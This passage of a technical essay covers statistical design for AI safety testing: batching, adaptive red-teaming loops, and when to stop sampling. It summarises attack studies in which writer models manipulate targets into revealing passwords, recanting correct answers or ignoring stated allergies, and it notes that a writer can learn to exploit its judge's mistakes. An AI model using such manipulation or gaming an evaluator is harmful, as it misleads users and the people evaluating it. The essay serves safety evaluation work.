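The loss varies across the other datasets in Jiang's dissertation. In a search for papers from one machine learning conference among about 40,000, the planning policy found 187 sequentially and 155 in batches of 25, a loss of 17%. For the same batch size, the loss was smaller when the budget was larger. Another search was for alloys that form metallic glass, which made up about 4% of a collection of 118,678. The policy found 305 sequentially and 295 in batches of 25, with no steady trend at the batch sizes in between. That experiment had only 30 repetitions.

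In all three datasets an item's label is fixed and the search sees it without error, which a safety tester can't count on.

### Near-copies

Apart from the loss caused by waiting for results, a batch can waste queries on near-duplicates. Suppose the five most suspicious queries in a pool are paraphrases of one another. Each has a 50% chance of failing, and they will all fail or all be safe. The pool also has plenty of unrelated queries, each with a 40% chance of failing. A tester who picks the top five will find no failures half the time, and the five answers together will provide one bit of information. Five of the unrelated queries would produce at least one failure 92% of the time and provide about 4.9 bits.

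A sequential tester would never have made this mistake. After the first paraphrase turned out safe, they would have dropped the other four.

If this is the last round, though, and the tester only wants a high count, the paraphrases are the right choice because they yield 2.5 expected failures rather than 2. Most safety testers would rightly object that five copies of one failure aren't worth five different failures. But the problem then is the objective, and the tester should count distinct weaknesses instead.

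### Imagined results

One remedy is to build the batch one query at a time. The tester picks the best query, assumes an outcome for it, updates the probabilities and picks the next, until there are b queries to send. This also works in asynchronous testing, where the tester can assume a result for every query whose verdict is still outstanding.

The choice of pretend result matters a lot. If the tester assumes that the first paraphrase was safe, the estimated chance of failure for the other four drops to zero, and the next pick is an unrelated query. If the tester assumes it failed, that chance rises to 100% and all four go into the batch. Jiang and colleagues tried four rules with the planning policy in the drug search. In batches of 50, assuming that every pending compound was inactive led to 269 finds, compared with 249 for assuming the most likely result, 221 for drawing the result at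 random, and 185 for assuming that every compound was active.

They also give a theoretical reason for assuming the worst luck. With the greedy policy, this rule builds a batch whose chance of containing at least one hit is at least 63% of the highest possible. The proof requires that a miss never makes any other item more promising. The 20-category example doesn't meet this condition, because exactly one category is weak, so a safe answer in one category makes the others more likely to be the weak one.

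Imagined results don't always improve on taking the top b. At every batch size in the drug search, the greedy policy found exactly as many compounds with imagined misses as without them, apparently because its ordinary batches were already varied enough.

### Scoring the batch as a whole

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, tackle redundancy by scoring the whole batch together. Their task is to choose which images a person should label so that a classifier learns as much as possible. The older method, BALD, scores each image by the mutual information between its label and the classifier's unknown parameters ω, and takes the b highest scores. This amounts to adding up the separate scores:

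I(y₁; ω) + I(y₂; ω) + … + I(y_b; ω)

If two images would give the classifier the same information, the sum counts that information twice. BatchBALD replaces the sum with the information that all the labels jointly give about ω, I(y₁, …, y_b; ω). The five paraphrases score five bits under the sum and one bit under BatchBALD.

To build a batch, BatchBALD starts with the highest-scoring image, then repeatedly adds whichever image raises the joint score most. The batch's joint score is guaranteed to be at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible. Kirsch and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, using a training set with three slightly different copies of every image. With batches of ten, BALD did worse than choosing images at random, while BatchBALD kept working well. On the ordinary digits, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labelled images to reach 95% accuracy, compared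 with 250 for BALD, and its performance was close to that of choosing one image at a time.

Joint scoring takes a lot of computation for large batches, because b yes/no results have 2^b possible combinations, or about a billion for b = 30. Kirsch and colleagues calculate the joint score exactly for roughly the first four images and estimate it from 10,000 random samples after that. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023) propose an approximation that takes less computation and is meant for larger batches in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*.

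A tester hunting for failures shouldn't copy the BatchBALD score, because it rewards information rather than failures. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which choosing the most uncertain items found far fewer hits than the greedy policy. Their own planning policy also scores queries jointly, but it adds whichever query most increases the expected number of hits over the whole search, averaged over up to 32 sampled sets of results for the queries already in the batch. The figures in the drug table are for this policy.

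### Diversity terms

A simpler fix is to subtract a penalty for resemblance, for example

score(x) = Pr(y = 1 | x, D) − λ × (similarity to the closest query already in the batch)

If paraphrases have similarity 1 and unrelated queries have similarity 0, any λ above 0.1 keeps the second paraphrase out of the batch. The tester has to choose both λ and the measure of similarity. Two prompts that look different may still exploit the same weakness.

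Some evidence suggests that variety helps. In the search for conference papers, Jiang measured how far apart the items in each batch were, and the policies with more varied batches generally found more papers. But variety for its own sake can hurt. Jiang also tried filling part of each batch with the most uncertain items and the rest with the most promising ones. In the drug search, this did worse than the plain greedy policy at every batch size, even with the best split chosen in hindsight. In the conference paper search, it beat the greedy policy at four of five batch sizes.

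### Parallel Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling uses random draws to vary the queries in a batch. The tester draws one possible version of the truth, in proportion to its current probability, and picks the query that would be best if that version were true. Repeating this b times fills the batch. In the 20-category test, after a single failure in category 7, about 69 of the next 100 queries would go to category 7 and one or two to each of the others.

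In *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*, Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017) studied this method for finding the highest point of an unknown function. The nearest safety task is finding the prompt with the most severe response. They measured regret, the gap between the true maximum and the best value found. After n sequential queries, the expected regret is at most of order √(Ψ log n / n), where Ψ is the most that n results could reveal about the function. With M queries running at once, up to M − 1 results are missing whenever the tester chooses the next query. The bound then grows by a factor of √ξ, where ½ log ξ is a limit on how much the missing results could add to what the tester already knows.

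If the tester first spreads somewhat more than M queries over the space, ξ stays below a constant however large M is. Running queries in parallel is then almost as good as running them in sequence, up to constant factors. This is compatible with the cost-of-parallelism theorem because the two results rest on different assumptions. Kandasamy and colleagues assume a function drawn from a Gaussian process, in which nearby points usually have similar values, so after good initial coverage a few missing results don't matter much. In Jiang's tree, every missing result on the path is essential. The initial coverage also takes queries, and with 100 in parallel it could use up much of a budget of 500.

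Kandasamy and colleagues also added an explicit diversity scheme to their method, but on many problems this made no difference or slightly worsened the results. When queries take varying amounts of time, they recommend asynchronous testing over waiting for whole batches, because their bounds are better for asynchronous testing when the total time is fixed.

Random exploration is wasteful in the last round of a search, because the tester has no later round in which to use what they learn. In the 20-category example, the tester would expect about 15 failures from the second and last round if they used Thompson sampling, and 21 if they sent all 100 queries to category 7.

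### The loss that remains

All of these methods make better use of results the tester already has. They can remove redundancy, but they can't replace results that haven't arrived. In the 20-category test, the tester doesn't know which category is weak before the first answer, so each query has a 2.45% chance of failing. A single batch of 200 queries therefore finds 4.9 failures on average, however the tester divides it among the categories. To raise that average to 23.8, the tester needs a second round or outside information about which category is weak, such as results from an earlier version of the model.

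The drug search gives a rough idea of how much of the loss is avoidable in practice. Working in batches of 100 reduced the number of compounds found by 62 for the greedy policy and by 32 for the planning policy. Careful batch design thus avoided about half of the greedy policy's loss. Some of the remaining 32 may also be avoidable, since the planning policy isn't the best possible, but we can't tell from the theory how many.

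## Fixed prompts against feedback in tests of language models

In the drug search, every compound was in the pool from the start, so feedback could only change which ones the policy tried. A tester of language models can also write new queries in response to earlier results, so feedback might be worth more. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that adaptive tests, which use earlier results to choose later prompts, find far more failures than fixed sets of prompts do. But in most of these comparisons, the adaptive test also had something else the fixed one lacked, such as a model to write its prompts or many more attempts at each case.

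### An adaptive loop against stored prompts

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research, describes a loop in which one model writes a query, the target model answers it, and a third model judges the answer. Each cycle sends a single query, so a run is fully sequential.

At the start of each cycle, a program chooses one of 12 risk categories, such as hallucination or excessive refusal, and one of 12 strategies for building a query. It may also pick a case from an existing benchmark to build on. The writer receives these choices along with excerpts from earlier answers in the same category, their scores and the judge's reasons. It must write a query that differs from recent ones, for example in setting, language or format. The judge then decides whether the answer is a failure and rates how serious it is, and the program saves the result for the next cycle.

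The program tries every category once before favouring any. It then mostly uses Thompson sampling, which sends more queries to categories with more failures. In one run of 99 queries, the first 12 found no failures and the 13th found one. Of the last 87 queries, 58 went to the two weakest categories. The results clearly steered the search, but this run doesn't show how many failures the same writer would have found without them.

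Zhang and colleagues tested seven target models: Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.6. They used three collections of cases, with 76 cases about known and emerging threats to AI systems, 760 about harmful requests, and 3,254 about agents that use tools. Each run had 1,000 queries with either of the first two collections and 3,200 with the third. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the queries and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged the answers.

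The static baseline sent the stored prompts to the target model unchanged, and the same judge scored the answers. CART produced a higher failure rate than the baseline for every target model that had one. The gap was widest for agents, where the stored prompts produced almost no failures. CART aims its queries at weak points, so its failure rates don't measure how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

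When Zhang and colleagues broke down the harmful-request results by the ability each query tested, some risk scores were higher with the stored prompts than under CART. On instruction following, for example, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.52 out of 5 with the stored prompts and 0.17 under CART.

### The effect of the test writer

In a further experiment on the collection of 76 cases, Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the target model and tried every combination of the seven models as writer and judge, for a total of 49 adaptive runs. The stored prompts gave failure rates of 0% to 5.5% (about four cases), depending on the judge. The adaptive runs gave rates of 8.1% to 77%.

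Feedback may not explain the whole difference. The stored-prompt test used no model to write prompts, whereas in the adaptive runs a capable model turned short benchmark cases into detailed scenarios. That model might have found many of the same failures without seeing any results.

The choice of writer strongly affected the failure rate. Across the seven judges, the rate averaged 57.8% with GPT-5.5 as the writer and between 12.7% (Gemini) and 25.8% (Grok) with the other six writers. Zhang and colleagues attribute 73.9% of the variation among the 49 runs to the writer and 5.6% to the judge. The remaining 20.5% combines chance with the effects of particular pairings, which can't be separated because the researchers ran each pairing only once.

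All 49 runs had feedback, so its presence can't explain the differences among them, and the 73.9% doesn't measure how much feedback contributed. GPT-5.5 may have written better queries from the start or made better use of the results, and this experiment can't separate the two.

The GPT-5.5 runs give a little evidence about the effect of feedback. Their average failure rate was 57.73% after 225 queries and 57.83% after 285, so the last 60 queries failed about 58% of the time, about the same rate as before. By then the runs had stopped getting better at finding failures. Feedback may have already helped as much as it could, but a good prompt writer with no feedback could also have produced a steady rate.

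The adaptive results could also have been inflated if the judge counted answers as failures too readily. To check this, Zhang and colleagues took 282 judgments from a run in which Kimi was writer, target model and judge, and had six other models review each one. The reviewers agreed with the original verdict in 98.9% of the 1,692 reviews. This is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because the run with Kimi in all three roles had a failure rate of 17.5% in the 49-run experiment, and at that rate a reviewer who called every answer safe would agree about 82% of the time. The reviewers were also all language models and saw the original judgment after forming their own. Still, the check makes it unlikely that wrong verdicts account for most of the gain.

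The judge had a second effect that a review of finished verdicts can't detect. The failure rate on the stored prompts was 4.1% with either Claude or Gemini as judge. When GPT-5.5 wrote the queries, the rate was 27.7% with Claude as judge and 77% with Gemini. Either the judges disagreed more about these harder cases, or their verdicts led GPT-5.5 to write different queries.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't isolate the contribution of each component. They suggest comparing CART with fixed and randomly expanded test sets at the same budget. The randomly expanded set would be especially useful, since its new prompts would be written without feedback from earlier results.

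### A writer with and without training

Huang, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford come closer to a fair comparison in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025). Their method, EMBER, uses reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write test messages. The model writes many versions of a message to the target model, each version gets a score based on the reply, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of message more likely. The control is the same kind of model with the same instructions but without this training.

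Two of their tasks concern ordinary reliability. In the self-contradiction task (73 cases), the target model has answered a question correctly, and the writer tries to make it say that it was wrong. In the memory task (only 20 cases), a user has mentioned a preference or restriction, such as a shellfish allergy, and the writer tries to get a reply that ignores it. Both tasks come from published benchmarks, whose fixed conversations serve as a second comparison. The figures below are success rates in percent, and the trained writer sends one message per case.

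| Target model | Self-contradiction: fixed benchmark | Untrained writer | Trained writer | Memory: fixed benchmark | Untrained writer | Trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 20.6 | 2.7 | 58.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 1.4 | 46.1 | 40.0 | 6.0 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0 | 2.7 | 51.6 | 35.0 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0 | 1.4 | 35.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
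| Qwen3 32B | 1.4 | 1.4 | 18.3 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 11.8 |

On self-contradiction, training the writer raised its success rate at least thirteenfold against every target model. General writing ability can't explain this, because the untrained writer had it too. The fixed benchmark, which dates from early 2024, had almost stopped exposing failures in the newer models, although they clearly still had the weakness.

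However, the trained writer had more attempts than the untrained one. It practised on the 73 cases it was later scored on, going through them three times and writing 32 messages per case each time, or about 7,000 in total. The success rates count only the messages it wrote after this practice. The untrained writer had no practice, and nobody counted how many cases it could have solved in 7,000 attempts. If it succeeded 1.4% of the time on every case, it would solve about 74% of them with 96 attempts at each. The real figure would probably be lower, because some cases are surely much harder than others, but it could be well above 1.4%.

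Memorizing the cases doesn't explain the gain either. When Huang and colleagues trained the writer on a single case against the Mistral model, it still succeeded on about 30% of the whole set on average, because it had found a weakness that applied to many questions.

The training also used richer feedback than most testers have. On self-contradiction, each message was scored using the probability the target model assigned to the words "I made a mistake", whether or not they appeared in its reply. A writer that fails almost every time learns little from a list of failures, but it can learn from which attempts came closer. A tester who receives only the text of the replies would need a judge that gives graded scores.

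This learning doesn't need a fully sequential test. The writer produced at least 32 messages for a case before it could learn from any of their scores, so the 7,000 messages came in at most 219 rounds. Huang and colleagues didn't vary the number of messages between updates, so we don't know whether 20 rounds would have been enough.

The high success rates also come from very little variety. Against Qwen3 8B, all the trained writer's messages followed one pattern, in which the user insists that the model has just made an error and demands an admission. Against Mistral, the writer simply stated a different answer. The fixed benchmark had at least three common patterns, which together made up 85% of its messages. A developer who wants a list of different weaknesses would get dozens of examples of the same weakness from the trained writer. Huang and colleagues got more variety by training several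 writers on different cases, though some of the resulting patterns rarely worked.

On the memory task, the trained writer beat the untrained one for every target model, but by a factor of only 1.4 to 3.1. The fixed benchmark beat the trained writer by a wide margin for three of the five models, even when the trained writer could send two messages instead of one. The benchmark has only 20 cases, so its 40% failure rate represents eight failures, and the exact rates are imprecise. Even so, well-chosen fixed conversations did better here than a weak writer trained on feedback from thousands of attempts.

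*Red-TTT* (2026), a more recent attack study, gives the same budget to a writer that learns from results and a frozen copy of it. The learner solved between 23% and 69% of the cases that the frozen copy had failed to solve in 120 queries. This comparison favours the learner, because the frozen copy might also have solved some of these cases with another 120 queries. But the biased choice of cases can't explain why, on one target model, the frozen copy needed about 17 times as many attempts to match the learner's overall success rate.

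### More feedback or more attempts

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the ICML machine learning conference, tests whether one model can manipulate another into breaking the rules of its task, for example by revealing a password. It has 21 scenarios and uses Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both as attackers and as targets. An attacker gets up to 15 attempts at a scenario and sees the target's replies to earlier attempts, but the target starts afresh each time. Each attempt is therefore a separate query, and together the attempts form a small sequential test.

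They ran 945 of these tests. Counting only the first attempt, the attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of the time. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range for 15 attempts, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

Much of this increase could come from trying more often. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each attempt, learning nothing from one to the next, would succeed within 15 attempts about 14% of the time, not far below the 16.8% for Gemini. A chance of about 0.6% per attempt would produce the 15-attempt results against Claude and GPT-5.4. At that rate, the chance of seeing no first-attempt successes in 315 tests would be about 18% for Claude and 12% for GPT-5.4, so such a result would not be very unusual. These calculations assume every scenario is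 equally hard. If a few scenarios are much easier than the rest, repetition explains less of the increase.

Extra attempts don't always help, even with feedback. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran 15 conversations of up to ten turns with three target models. The attack succeeded in four, three on the first turn and one on the second. The other 11 ran all ten turns without success. In the second-turn success, the attacker had changed its approach after a refusal, so feedback may have helped.

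Several factors may explain the difference between the two studies. The target models in Owiredu-Ashley's study remembered the conversation, and many became more resistant as it went on. Jain and colleagues found a similar effect in a separate experiment, where giving the target models a memory reduced the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker was also weaker in later turns. It was trained on single-turn examples and tended to drift from its goal in long conversations. He ran only one conversation for each combination of goal and target model, so he cautions against generalizing about early success.

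Even if the later turns of a conversation add nothing, a tester may gain a lot by using one conversation to plan the next.

### Withholding the results

To separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts, a tester can keep the number of attempts the same and hide the results. Jain and colleagues did this on three of their scenarios, allowing 15 attempts per test. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the target model's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 tests, while the same attacker without that history succeeded in none of 36. The samples are small, so the true success rate with history could be anywhere from about 22% to 52%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

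This is the strongest evidence so far that feedback itself helps a language model find failures. But the attacker without history couldn't see what it had already tried, so it may have written nearly the same query repeatedly. Someone who writes 15 queries in advance can make them different from one another. Some of the gap may therefore come from avoiding near-copies rather than from using the replies. Testing an attacker that could see its own attempts but not the replies would show how much, but Jain and colleagues don't report results for one.

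In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) withheld results in a different way. Their method starts with a fixed test. A second model analyzes some of the questions and the target model's answers, generates a hypothesis about what is difficult for the target model, and writes new questions to test that hypothesis. A judge discards invalid questions, and the program discards those too similar to earlier ones.

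In one experiment on legal questions, the writer saw the same kind of sample with or without the target model's results. The writer produced significantly harder questions when it knew which ones the target had answered correctly and which it had got wrong, and harder questions still when it also saw the target's reasoning on the ones it had got wrong. The benefit grew with the number of examples, up to about 16 to 32. Most of this information came from the initial fixed test, so a tester could collect it in one batch and write the new questions in a second.

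In both versions, the writer also received feedback on its own new questions, so the difference measures only what the first test's results add to that feedback. On another benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, seeing the target model's reasoning didn't help the writer. Brown and colleagues describe their datasets as relatively small and noisy, with about 40 questions per evaluation. As in CART, the choice of writer mattered a lot. When they tested whether GPT-4o's forecasts were consistent with one another, its inconsistency score was 0.33 with Llama 3.1 70B as the writer and 0.62 with DeepSeek-R1.

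*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compared attack tests that the same model wrote with and without feedback on which source material to use. Feedback led to substantially more successes. The version that prioritized success most strongly produced tests that were more alike, while a milder version kept the variety but had a lower success rate.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a fixed library of tests, so no new prompts are written and feedback can only change the order in which the tests are tried. It allows a small number of attempts per case and uses the same judge throughout. For two of the three target models, an order based on past success rates was close to the best possible, so feedback could add little. Feedback helped most when a new defence had made the old success rates a poor guide.

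Past results can thus replace some feedback, but only if the target model resembles the ones they came from. Jain and colleagues saved the queries from 62 successful attacks and resent them unchanged. The attacks worked 67% of the time against the same target model and 12% of the time against the other two. A fixed list compiled from one model's failures would therefore have missed most of the opportunities against another. Brown and colleagues had more success with their questions, which generally transferred well from stronger target models to weaker ones. Repeated attacks sometimes failed even against the same model because models don't always respond to the same query in the same way, so a tester who relies on a single result will sometimes draw the wrong conclusion.

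### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only the number of rounds while keeping the writer, budget and judge the same, and a brief search turned up no others that do. Jain and colleagues compared 15 attempts with history and 15 without, but nothing in between, so we can't tell from their results whether three rounds of five would have been nearly as good.

The experiment would be simple to set up. The same writer, with the same instructions, would send, say, 480 queries to one target model in 1, 2, 4, 16 or 480 rounds. In every version it would see all the queries it had already written, including those in the current batch, but only the results from completed rounds. Seeing its earlier queries would keep the writer from repeating itself by accident in the one-batch version. The writer would also need to know how many rounds were left, so it didn't waste the last one on exploring.

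The judge that guides the search shouldn't produce the final count. A writer that learns from a judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and has more opportunity with 480 rounds than with two. Huang and colleagues guarded against this on the memory task by using a stronger model for the final scores than for training. In this experiment, a second judge that wasn't told the number of rounds could score every answer. It should count distinct weaknesses as well as total failures, because EMBER's trained writer would do very well on one measure and poorly on the other.

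Another version worth adding would give the writer results from a different target model while the writer believes they are real. If the writer did as well with these as with the true results, the benefit would have come from seeing more examples of queries and answers, which the tester could supply in advance.

Each version would need several runs, since a lucky discovery in the first round can affect every later round. If the number of failures typically varied by 20% from run to run, the tester would need about 16 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference between two of them. The five main versions would then take 38,400 queries for one target model. CART's main runs would have taken 36,400 if all seven target models used their full budgets on all three collections, so a large laboratory could run the experiment. The tester should repeat it on at least a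 few different models, because results from a model with one obvious weakness and a model with many slight ones could easily support opposite conclusions about how many rounds are enough.

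## Measuring a failure rate: when to stop and where to sample next

A tester who only wants to know how often a model fails doesn't need to write clever new queries. As the sample of 400 logged requests showed, batching doesn't make an estimate from random draws less precise, but it keeps the tester from stopping early or moving queries to where they would help more.

### A test with no failures

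Suppose a tester draws 300 queries independently and the target model fails on none of them. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at p = 0.99%, so the tester can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate. After n queries without a failure, the upper bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 queries without a failure, regardless of how many batches they are split into.

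The rule requires independent draws. Thirty prompts sent ten times each also produce 300 answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.5, the 300 answers carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 5.5% instead of 1%.

### Wald's test, one query at a time and in batches

Often the tester only needs to decide between two failure rates, not estimate the rate. Suppose a rate of 1% is acceptable and a rate of 5% isn't. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting a model with a 1% rate and at most a 5% chance of accepting one with a 5% rate. With a fixed sample, exact binomial probabilities give a minimum of 181 queries, and the tester accepts the model if it fails on four or fewer. This test rejects a 1% model 3.6% of the time and accepts a 5% model 4.9% of the time. With 180 queries, it would accept the 5% model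 5.1% of the time.

Abraham Wald developed a sequential alternative for quality control in the 1940s. His sequential probability ratio test keeps a running score. Each result changes the score by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at 5% than at 1%:

- a failure adds ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.609
- a safe answer adds ln(0.95/0.99), or −0.0412

The model fails the test if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.944, and passes if it reaches −2.944.

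A model with no failures passes after 72 queries, since 2.944 divided by 0.0412 is 71.4. Each failure postpones a pass by about 40 queries, so a model with one failure passes after 112. A model fails the test if it has two failures within the first 8 queries, three within the first 48, or four within the first 88.

Now suppose the tester sends queries in batches of 50. After 50 safe answers the score is only −2.06, so a clean run continues to 100. A run with one failure ends at 150 instead of 112. Checking the score less often makes the test overshoot its boundaries. Wald's error limits still hold, and both error rates fall below 2%, but the test uses more queries than it needs to meet the error rates the tester chose.

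A plan designed for batches does better. Suppose the tester sends 75 queries, passes the model if there are no failures, and rejects it if there are four or more. Otherwise, they send another 117 and pass the model if the two batches produce four or fewer failures in total. This plan rejects a model with a 1% failure rate 4.4% of the time and passes a model with a 5% failure rate 4.9% of the time.

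| Plan | Clean run ends after | Average queries, 1% model | Average queries, 5% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of 181 | 181 | 181 | 181 |
| Wald's boundaries, batches of 50 | 100 | 166 | 131 |
| Two rounds, 75 then 117 if needed | 75 | 136 | 129 |
| Wald's test, one query at a time | 72 | 113 | 79 |

For a model that fails 1% of the time, pausing once to check the results gives the tester about two-thirds of the average saving from a fully sequential test. For a model that fails 5% of the time, it gives about half. Factory inspectors use two-round plans of this kind, and election auditors use sequential tests to decide when they have checked enough ballots.

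The sequential test is slower for models whose failure rate is between the two rates. At a failure rate of 2.5%, it takes about 157 queries on average. No fixed number of queries is sure to be enough, so the tester also needs to set a maximum.

### Looking more than once

Wald's boundaries remain valid however often the tester checks the results, but an ordinary confidence bound does not. A tester who relies on an ordinary bound and keeps extending the test until the model passes can easily pass a model whose failure rate is too high.

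Suppose the limit is 1% and the tester plans to send 299 queries, because no failures in 299 queries would put the upper bound just under 1%. The model fails once, so the tester extends the sample to 473 queries, where a single failure would still give a bound below 1%. After a second failure they extend it to 628, and after a third to 773. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing at each of these sample sizes taken alone. But this tester gives it four chances, so its overall chance of passing is 10.7%.

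Medical researchers face the same problem when they monitor a running clinical trial. If they apply the usual 5% test at five equally spaced points, their chance of a false alarm is about 14%. In a group-sequential design, they fix the number of looks in advance and require stronger evidence at each look than the usual test does, so the overall error rate stays at 5%. The two best-known designs are by Stuart Pocock (1977) and Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming (1979). The table shows how many standard errors the result must be from the value under test before the researchers may stop.

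| Look | Uncorrected test | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early, but a study that runs to the end needs about 21% more data than a one-look study with the same 90% chance of detecting a real effect. O'Brien and Fleming's design needs only about 3% more but almost never stops at the first look. Pocock's design would be better for a tester who expects most models to be clearly good or clearly bad, and O'Brien and Fleming's for one who expects close decisions.

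Both sets of boundaries assume roughly normal data, which is a poor approximation when failures are rare. If a model fails on 1% of queries, a batch of 50 produces 0.5 failures on average. For tests like this, the tester should calculate exact binomial probabilities, as in the two-round plan above.

### Intervals that survive constant checking

A group-sequential design works only if the tester sticks to the planned looks. A confidence sequence removes this restriction. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it as a series of sets C₁, C₂, …, one after each query, such that

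P(the true rate lies outside Cₜ for any t) ≤ α

With α = 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every set in the confidence sequence contains the true rate. The tester can therefore look at the results after every query and stop for any reason without losing the guarantee. An ordinary confidence interval guarantees 95% coverage only at a sample size fixed in advance.

A tester can build a confidence sequence from imaginary bets. To test whether the failure rate could be 1%, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each result at odds that would be fair if the rate were 1%. If the rate is 1%, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most one in 20. Twentyfold growth is therefore good evidence against 1%, whenever it happens. The tester does the same for every other possible rate and keeps the rates that the bets haven't ruled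 out.

Suppose the tester bets as though the true rate were 0.2%. Each safe answer multiplies the stake against 1% by 0.998/0.99, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. The tester can then rule out 1% after 373 queries with no failures, or after 574 with one. The ordinary bounds, which allow only one look at the results, needed 299 and 473, so unlimited looks require 74 and 101 extra queries. A tester who bet everything on seeing no failures could rule out 1% after 299 queries, but a single failure would reduce the stake to zero.

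### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Some testers have no pass mark and want to know the failure rate to within a few points. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a UK AISI tool for such cases that works with Inspect. It tracks a Bayesian credible interval, the range that contains the true score with a stated probability (97% by default), given the data and the tool's prior assumptions. The tool stops testing when the interval is narrower than a chosen width δ. It applies this rule to the repetitions of each task and to each group of tasks. A second rule can end the test if the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking.

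Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, using pass/fail scores, 0–10 ratings and continuous scores, each at low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks, ten repetitions per task and δ = 0.05, or about 2.5 points either way. He ran all the planned trials and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have eliminated between 57% and 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score at the stopping point differed from the score on all the trials by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. Pass/fail scores allowed the smallest reduction in trials, 73% on average, because each answer provides at most one bit of information. Continuous scores allowed a 95% reduction.

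These savings depend on how many trials the original plan included. With 100 tasks and five repetitions, using the same δ removed about 60% of the trials across three benchmarks. Pilditch also checked ordinary random samples of the same size as the stopped runs. For pass/fail scores, their average was within 0.017 of the full result. So the tool saves the tester from having to guess the sample size, but a tester who had guessed correctly could have obtained a similar estimate in one batch.

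A stable estimate near zero can be misleading. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and suggests stopping once they are precise enough for the purpose. But if the first 20 answers to a prompt are all safe, the estimate stays at zero the whole time, and the true failure rate could still be almost 14%. After 50 safe answers, it could still be almost 6%.

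As a safeguard for such cases, Optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ when the estimated score is below 1%. In a test on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65%, Optstop stopped after 120 trials without the safeguard and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

In that simulation, Pilditch had set the safeguard to apply below 10%. The default is 1%, and an estimate of 2.7%, like the one at trial 120, would not trigger it at that setting. The safeguard applies only to low scores, because Pilditch was mainly concerned with missing a rare success on a difficult task. If a safety tester scores each safe answer as 1 and each failure as 0, a model that fails 0.5% of the time scores 99.5% and gets no extra caution. The tester should score failures as 1 instead. None of the nine main settings tested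 the safeguard, since the lowest score was about 5%.

The intervals can also be too narrow. In simulations of pass/fail tests with fixed samples of 20 to 100 tasks, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. When every task had a true rate of exactly 0% or 100%, the intervals never contained it. Early stopping didn't cause these results, since the simulated tests had none. Pilditch justifies early stopping by the Bayesian principle that conclusions from given data don't depend on the rule that ended data collection. This is correct if one accepts the tool's prior assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee how often the intervals will contain the true rate. A tester who needs that guarantee should use a confidence sequence.

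### Queries already running

When a stopping rule is met, some queries are usually still running. Inspect's skipping hook can skip a sample only before it starts, and the early-stopping interface documented by UK AISI has no method for cancelling one that is running. Running samples therefore finish, and the tester pays for them.

In one of Pilditch's runs, the data met the stopping rule at trial 247, but live testing ended at trial 259, a difference he attributes to trials already in progress. The overrun can be much larger. If 100 queries run at once, a clean Wald test that should end after 72 results will already have used about 171 queries, nearly as many as the fixed sample of 181.

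The tester should decide in advance whether late results count. If a model passes after 72 safe answers and the other 99 then include six failures, few people would accept the original verdict. With a confidence sequence, the tester can add the late results because the guarantee also covers every later interval.

### Moving queries to where they help most

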